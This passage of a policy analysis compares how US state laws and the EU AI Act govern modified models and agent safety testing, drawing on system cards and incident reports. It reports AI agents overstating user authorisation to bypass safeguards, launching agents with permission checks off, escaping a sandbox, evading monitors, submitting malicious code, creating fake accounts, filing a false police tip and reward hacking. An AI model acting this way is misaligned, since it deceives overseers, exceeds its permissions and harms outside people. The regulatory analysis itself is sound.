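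Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and they must describe and justify those points in their safety framework. The triggers may depend on elapsed time, added training compute, a new group of users or new tools. The code leaves companies some of the discretion they have under the state laws, but a regulator sees how they justify their choices.

The public may see very little of these reports. Signatories send them to the AI Office through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must justify that status in the report. A substantially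 modified model that needs a public report in California may therefore have only a confidential one in the EU.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that compute is a poor guide to what a modification does. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. They observe that some fine-tuning methods achieve the same change with much less computation than others. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one. And what a model tends to do (its propensities) may change while its capabilities stay the same.

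For example, brief fine-tuning that removes a safeguard may use a tiny fraction of 1% of the original compute. Under the guidelines' wording, this could count as a significant change in systemic risk, but it would not meet the compute indicator.

The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It argues that the high threshold supports innovation because most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. It also expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data, which makes the duties on documentation and copyright worthwhile. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion now, but it calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and may change it as companies spend more on modifying models.

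Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Their preferred method is to test both models and score them in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores, d = Σ|o_i − a_i|, where o_i is the original model's score in domain i and a_i is the altered model's. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the altered model scores 5, 3, 4 and 2, the distance is 2. The altered model would count as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

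Adding up the differences makes gradual change visible. If two updates each raise a score by half a point, the total difference from the original is one point. But losses count as much as gains, so a model that fine-tuning had only damaged could qualify as new.

The study also considers comparing the two models' answers question by question with a measure called CAPA, κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). Here c_obs is how often the models agree, weighted by the probabilities they give each answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If observed agreement is 0.9 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.75. This method can detect a narrow change if the questions cover the subject it affects.

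Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad scores because the act defines general-purpose models by their range of tasks. That is a good reason when judging whether a model is still general-purpose. It is less persuasive for systemic risk, where a narrow gain in, say, knowledge of pathogens may matter most, and broad scores could easily miss it. They suggest adding a profile of propensities, which might detect the loss of safeguards, but leave this to future work.

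The study also does not offer a rule that the Commission could adopt immediately. It sets no threshold, which it describes as a policy choice, and it recommends experiments to find out whether easily obtained measures, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour for each common method of modification. The Joint Research Centre published the study as the work of outside experts, not as the Commission's position. Under a behavioural test, unlike the compute rule, a small company would have to run evaluations just to learn whether it had any duties. The case for such a test is strongest for modifications of models with systemic risk, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

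### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand information from providers;
- evaluate their models;
- require them to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

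Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can evaluate models even before they are on the market. The same powers apply to a downstream modifier that has become a provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for most companies because their turnover is below €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. To answer such a request, a company that has modified a model would need a record of the compute it used for the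 modification and, if it can find or estimate it, the compute used to train the original. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on others' models.

Companies may have to keep those records for a long time. The Commission has five years after an infringement to impose fines. Under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

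## How is the safety testing of agents documented?

Developers document their tests of agents mainly in system cards, and much of the information about agents in those cards goes beyond what state laws require. The laws require a large frontier developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to test a model as an agent or disclose which tools and permissions the model had during a test. In California and New York, nobody outside the company has to check the results. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether the company complied with the law, not whether its agents are safe.

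### Where agents enter the laws

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "agent" is not one of them. The law covers agents through its definition of catastrophic risk, which lists three kinds of conduct by a model. Two of them mostly describe agents: committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. A large developer's framework must cover both, including when the developer uses the agent internally.

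The statute's definition is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. In AGORA's copy of the statute, expert-level help to a human is enough for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, but for a cyberattack the model itself must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal directs an agent and approves each step may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. A developer that assesses this danger and publishes the result is arguably doing more than the statute requires.

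The exclusion for harm done "in combination with other software" applies only if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose an agent has access to a bank's payment system. If the model moves money to an account it was told not to use, it has clearly contributed to the loss. If the model orders one correct payment and a bug in the scaffold repeats it a million times, the model arguably has not contributed. The case is harder if the scaffold gives the model far more access than its task needs and the model misuses that access. The exclusion gives a developer an argument for leaving scaffold failures out of its report, though it doesn't prevent the developer from testing models and scaffolds together.

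Even for risks that are clearly covered, a developer could comply by describing a model's hacking ability in either one paragraph or fifty pages.

### A system card compared with the statute

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to the same weights. Fable is generally available and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 5.1 card therefore covers two products that may behave differently as agents, and Anthropic states which one it used in each test.

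The basic items on the statutory list, such as a support page, a usage policy and the fact that the model produces only text, take up little of the card. Anthropic also names the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It applies this framework to "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes". The whole card was voluntary if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but SB 53 does not require a transparency report to give training compute, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the law required the card.

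OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later and gives more figures on some of the same subjects. The table relates the main findings about agents in the two cards to SB 53, assuming both models are above the threshold.

| Subject | Reported finding | Status under SB 53 | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Anthropic: risk now "low", previously "very low" | Summary required | How much activity it monitored |
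| Ability to do AI research | Anthropic: well below its human researchers | Probably voluntary | The threshold for concern |
| Cyber ability | Anthropic: its strongest model yet; OpenAI: "Critical" | Summary required for unsupervised attacks | Individual scores, tools, time allowed |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI: 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks | Usually voluntary | Types of attack, number of attempts |
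| Malicious requests to agents | Anthropic: refusals similar to recent models | Usually voluntary | Refusal rates |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic: most tests run in-house | Extent of involvement required | Dates of access, versions tested |

In assessing autonomy, Anthropic considers both whether a model could replace its researchers and whether it might act against the company's wishes. The second risk corresponds to evading control, so the statute requires a summary. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The ability to do AI research is not one of the statute's three kinds of conduct, although it could make them more likely.

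The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs) and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The card's summary doesn't state how many completions were monitored, but if there were ten million, there could have been almost 1,000 cases.

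In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its visible reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. Anthropic reports a similar ability in Mythos 5.1 and treats it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can avoid being flagged.

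Outsiders can also disagree about what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the conclusion in Anthropic's November card that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had cited the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up as evidence that the risk was limited. METR's range includes values above and below two, so it does not settle the matter. SB 53 requires a summary of the result but lets the company set the threshold and judge whether a model has crossed it.

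Anthropic reports that the 5.1 models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released, and it names four sets of tests on exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's finding is closer to the statute's wording than Anthropic's. An assessment of that ability is plainly about unsupervised cyberattacks, so a large developer must summarise it.

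**Prompt injection** is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI reports that resistance to these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19).

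OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also used in training, so people using different methods might succeed more often. It also commissioned tests from an outside company, Gray Swan. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and web browsing separately, which helps readers interested in one kind of agent. SB 53 doesn't mention prompt injection, and the damage prompt injection usually causes, such as stolen emails or a fraudulent purchase, is far below the law's catastrophic threshold.

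**Harmful tool use.** Anthropic tests whether agents refuse malicious requests, such as writing code for an attack. Mythos 5.1 refused about as often as recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison, though it helped most readily with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran the Opus tests in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in computer-use settings. These tests didn't include the extra safeguards that customers' agents would have, so the results describe the model better than the finished product.

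**Outside evaluators.** The statute requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Anthropic says it ran most evaluations itself and names METR among its outside testers. It also reports that one partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains many details that the word "extent" can leave out. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After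 SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The tested versions used the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a result for "the model" would have meant little without the safeguard configuration.

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to describe an agent's scaffold, tools, permissions or effort (how much computation it may spend on a task). Developers disclose some of these details, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. But a company that plans to run the model in a different scaffold with wider permissions cannot learn from the model's system card how that agent will behave.

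Cards do contain findings that a company might leave out of its marketing. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, contrasts OpenAI's launch announcement with the model's card. The announcement reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. The card also described outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission but continued without receiving it.

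Developers also revise cards after release. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The state laws probably did not require that appendix, since a new scaffold around the same weights is not clearly a new or modified model. Going by the section numbers Mowshowitz gives, Anthropic's November card has separate sections on sandbox escapes and on publishing harmful content to public software registries, neither of which had its own heading in the September card.

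### What regulators receive in private

Large developers also use agents extensively themselves, to write code and run experiments, and the public has no right to see their assessments of the risk from this internal use. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these assessments, which are exempt from the public records law, and must restrict them to staff who need to know. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but the statute does not require it to publish information from the summaries, even in anonymous form. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

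Some companies publish a lot about internal use anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, describes how the company monitors its own agents, the sandboxes it uses, and the review a model undergoes before staff may use it. It claims that catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. If that is right, the assessments that SB 53 keeps confidential cover the setting where this danger is greatest.

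OpenAI's September card describes encryption of the model's weights, alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop an agent's work. OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet these requirements. Its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal deployment. The state can compare such accounts with the confidential summaries, but outsiders cannot. A materially false public statement would break the law.

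The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice is also confidential, but the code is much more specific about how to test an agent. Evaluations should match how people are expected to use the model, including with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may be full records of an agent's actions, and a regulator can use them to judge whether the agent failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed.

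| | Public transparency report | Internal-use summary (California) | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| When due | By the day of deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Before the model goes on the market, with later updates |
| Main subject | Risks from a deployed model | Risks from the developer's own use | Risks from every version on the market or in use |
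| Scaffold and tools in tests | No rule | No rule | Should match expected use |
| Sample outputs | Not required | Not required | Required |

The public therefore gets the longest documents, but the AI Office has the best opportunity to check how a company tested its agents.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute about SB 53 concerned a model for coding agents. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released the model without them.

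OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

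The case depends on what the framework meant and whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge either, because OpenAI wrote the framework and has an obvious interest in how it is read, and the main evidence on autonomy was OpenAI's own testing. SB 53's defence for good faith and reasonableness covers false or misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not by itself be a defence. But an ambiguous framework is hard to enforce, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

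### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

In 2026 several agents affected real websites and software projects during tests. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

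On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI had also tightened its controls on training and testing after what it called "the Hugging Face incident" in its September card. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share models.

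None of the Claude cases appears to be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. The only remaining category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring.

The model deceived a software maintainer in the British test and the police in the Philadelphia case, not Anthropic, so neither incident fits that description. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the compute threshold.

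The cases in Anthropic's September card come closer to requiring a report. When Mythos 5.1 overstated a user's authorisation to get around a permission check during internal work, it arguably deceived its developer to subvert a control, and this did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic had to report this only if the behaviour also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's finding that the model was only trying to finish its task suggests that the catastrophic risk was limited, but the company raised its overall estimate of alignment risk that summer. The company first judges for itself whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that one does not, the state may never learn of it.

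California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses, although regulators could learn from these events before anyone is hurt. Legislators amended the bill to limit some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, as the Assembly committee noted. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect incidents in which models gain unauthorised access to become more frequent and serious, and conclude that California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The EU's code is broader. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and it treats a near miss as a possible reason to update the Model Report.

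The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after the companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without meeting every duty that applies to a finished product. On this argument, an agent that breaks out of an experiment is still part of that experiment.

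The exemption's limits weaken the argument. It doesn't apply to later tests of a model already on the market, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions". The companies could reply that the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, whereas these agents reached real systems by accident. That reply fits the definition, but it would put a company that planned a real-world trial under stricter rules than one whose containment failed. The Commission could avoid the dispute by asking whether each company's risk assessments for models already on sale took account of what happened in its tests.

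### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have their compliance checked by someone outside the company. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins explain that neither party may have a financial interest in the other and that payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

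The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), failing to have an audit done can itself lead to a civil penalty.

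Such an audit would help with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The act requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor would have to decide what the framework meant. The auditor could also examine the test results behind the company's decision. If the auditor found a material deviation, the company would have to publish that finding, subject to redactions.

But an auditor can find that a company has complied with a weak framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests, try the agent in a different scaffold or decide whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible. A company that promises only to "consider" prompt injection could pass the audit even if it considered it only briefly. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, and the state receives only the redacted copy of the audit report.

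Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Many of the people who know most about testing agents work for the developers or are paid by them to evaluate models. The ban on financial interests could exclude some of the paid evaluators if a fee for earlier testing counts as an interest in the company.

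## What is published about agents built on another company's model?

Companies that build agents on other companies' models usually publish much more about what the agents can do than about how safe they are. The latest AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found agent-specific safety documentation for only four, all made by companies that also train the underlying models. Unlike most such companies, Cursor and Cognition, which make coding agents, retrain open-weight models themselves. Cursor has probably done enough training to become a model provider under EU law, but its Composer models seem to fall well below the threshold in the American state laws.

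### What the AI Agent Index found

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public by 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. They used language models to search for candidates and found 95. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task with little supervision, plan towards a general goal, make changes through tools and adapt to new tasks. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in the field's safety commitments or transparency rankings. Finally, the product had to be public, ready to use and general-purpose. The general-purpose requirement excluded GitHub Copilot and other agents that only write code, but not Claude Code, which can do other work through code.

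The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents that qualified. Eight of the 45 covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of those 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex had documented testing by outsiders. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By comparison, nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

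Agents for business workflows had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. An outside firm had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI models, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that users can hardly interrupt once it starts.

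The index counts only information about the agent itself, so an entry can be empty even if the underlying model was tested. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish system cards. The restriction is reasonable because an agent's tools, memory and permissions affect what it does. Companies may also have tested their agents privately. The researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

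The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found limited information on safety. The two editions used different selection criteria, so their counts can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. It released its first Composer model in October 2025, on the same day that Cognition released a rival coding model, SWE-1.5. The programmer Simon Willison noted that neither company seemed willing to name its base model. Cognition described its base model only as a "leading open-source base model".

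In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, again without naming a base model. A user soon found a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in data from Cursor's service. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi and wrote that about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base, as quoted in *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

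Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses the base model and the training method. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a copy of its own scaffold. It chose Kimi over two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, after testing the models' knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of edits and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor also considered how efficiently each would run, but the report does not list safety as a criterion.

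Cursor ran coding benchmarks on the finished Composer 2 and tested how well it followed instructions, handled interruptions and avoided editing files when the user had only asked a question. These tests matter to customers, and unrequested edits are a real risk with agents. But the report includes no test of whether the model would help a criminal or could carry out a cyberattack by itself. In one benchmark, OpenAI's safety filters blocked eight tasks set for OpenAI's models, and Cursor scored these as failures. This is a normal way to measure performance, but it means a model with fewer safeguards can score higher.

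Some safety information appears among the engineering details. During training, the agent worked in isolated virtual machines, and a proxy controlled its internet access. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the launch post for the next version, describes reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from software. In one case, it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring agents, but the post doesn't report how often they occurred.

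In August, Cursor also obtained a private certification called AIUC-1. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes an audit by the firm Schellman and several thousand test scenarios covering insecure code, leaked secrets and destructive commands. The evaluators tested the agents with Cursor's own safeguards in a typical business configuration, so the results describe the product better than a base model's card could. Cursor must repeat the tests at least quarterly to keep the certificate. The announcement doesn't name the model used in the tests, and the detailed results are available only through Cursor's trust portal. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that a venture-backed startup created the standard and that a certificate's value will depend partly on how the scheme is governed.

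Moonshot also gives Composer's users little public safety information, at least about its agents. Staufer and colleagues found information for only one of eight safety entries for Moonshot's own agent, which tied for the lowest count in their index. That finding predates Kimi K2.5 and doesn't show how Moonshot tested that model. Cursor's technical report contains no safety results for the base model.

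### The legal tests applied to Composer

Cursor has not published Composer's training compute in FLOP, but its statements allow a rough estimate. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). K2.5 uses 32 billion active parameters, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from the same Kimi weights.

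| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Base model (FLOP) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Added by Cursor (FLOP) | 9 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Total as a share of the state threshold | 12% | 20% |
| Cursor's training compared with the base model's | 3 times | 5.7 times |

On these figures, neither model is a frontier model under the state laws, even if the base model's training counts towards Cursor's total. The estimate leaves out whatever training Moonshot added between K2 and K2.5. If that doubled the base figure, Composer 2.5's total would be 4 × 10^25, still well below the 10^26 threshold. Composer 2.5 would reach the threshold only if the base model had taken five times as much compute as estimated.

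The EU result is very different, and Cursor would normally count as a provider. A modifier normally becomes a provider once it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and Cursor used about three times the original compute for Composer 2, or about nine times the EU threshold. This conclusion depends on the shares of compute, not on the FLOP estimate. Robinson may have been counting chip time or cost rather than operations, but correcting for that would change the result only if Cursor's share of the total fell from three quarters to less than one quarter.

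If Cursor offers Composer in the EU, Cursor is probably the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the technical report, people use Composer to answer questions and write plans as well as to write code, so an objection that it is too specialised to count would be weak.

Composer 2.5 would also be presumed to carry systemic risk, because its estimated total training compute is twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Composer 2 is too close to the threshold to classify, since its total would be almost exactly 10^25 if the base model's share was 30% rather than 25%. Providers of such models report mostly to the AI Office in confidence, so the lack of public results for Composer doesn't show that Cursor has neglected any EU duty.

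### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). By 1 December it had renamed the product Grok Build, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). The purchase shows that SB 53 treats a corporate group's revenue differently from its computing power.

If Cursor remains a separate subsidiary, SpaceX's revenue, which is far above $500 million, counts towards Cursor's. But the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, doesn't add SpaceX's training compute to Cursor's. Revenue alone doesn't make a company a frontier developer, so Cursor would still have no duties for Composer 2.5.

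If SpaceX absorbed Cursor completely, the two would be a single legal person. SpaceX would be a frontier developer if it had trained a Grok model above the threshold, but it still wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on Composer 2.5, which by the estimate above isn't a frontier model.

Joint training is harder to classify. In May, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using "10x more total compute". Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that the partnership's first model came out in July, before the purchase was complete. If Cursor meant ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the larger model would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the state threshold.

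If the real total was 1.8 × 10^26 and each company was responsible for half, neither would have used 10^26 by itself. But Cursor planned to use SpaceXAI's data centre, so both companies arguably used all the computing power.

### Cognition's coding models

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, now names its base models. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that they trained SWE-1.7 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) both name Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the base model.

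SWE-2.1, released on 24 November, is the more important case for safety because it is much better at hacking than SWE-2. It scored 27.3% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 12.1% for SWE-2. Cognition made both models from Kimi K3, so the difference came from Cognition's own training. SWE-2.1 also beat Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's later version, which scored 20.7%, but scored below Claude Opus 5.5, at 34.5%. Cognition had aimed to improve general ability and performance on long coding tasks, and it describes the cybersecurity gain as a result of that work.

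Cognition published this finding voluntarily, and it is more informative than the basic transparency report that SB 53 requires of a smaller frontier developer. However, it measures only what the model can do, and a company deploying the agent would also need to know whether the model refuses malicious requests.

Kimi K3 is probably below the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Cognition lists SWE-2 as having 104 billion active parameters, so K3 presumably has the same number. At that size, training would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens, ten times the amount used for Kimi K2. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion, so K3 may well be a model with systemic risk. In that case, Cognition would become the provider of a new model with systemic risk if its reinforcement learning used more than a third as much compute as K3's training. Benchmark gains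 don't show how much compute Cognition used, because a small amount of effective training can raise scores a lot.

Cognition was more cautious with the weights of a smaller model, SWE-2 Flash. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) names Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, as the base. Cognition planned to share the weights of SWE-2 Flash only with industry partners and researchers, citing cyber risks. Even without a formal risk report, readers can infer from this that Cognition considered misuse.

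### Other laws that reach modifiers and deployers

Another California transparency law, the Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act, is more likely to cover Cursor and Cognition. It has been in force since January 2026 and has no compute threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) explains that it applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model as well as to those that build one. These companies must disclose 12 categories of information, including the training data's sources, its intellectual property status and whether it contains personal information. The state may be able to enforce the law through its general unfair competition statute.

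For a derivative, a summary of training data could reveal things that the frontier laws leave out. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor used for Composer 2.5's additional training as undisclosed. A summary might show whether that data included many examples of software exploits. But the law concerns what went into the model, so a company could comply fully without testing the model for safety.

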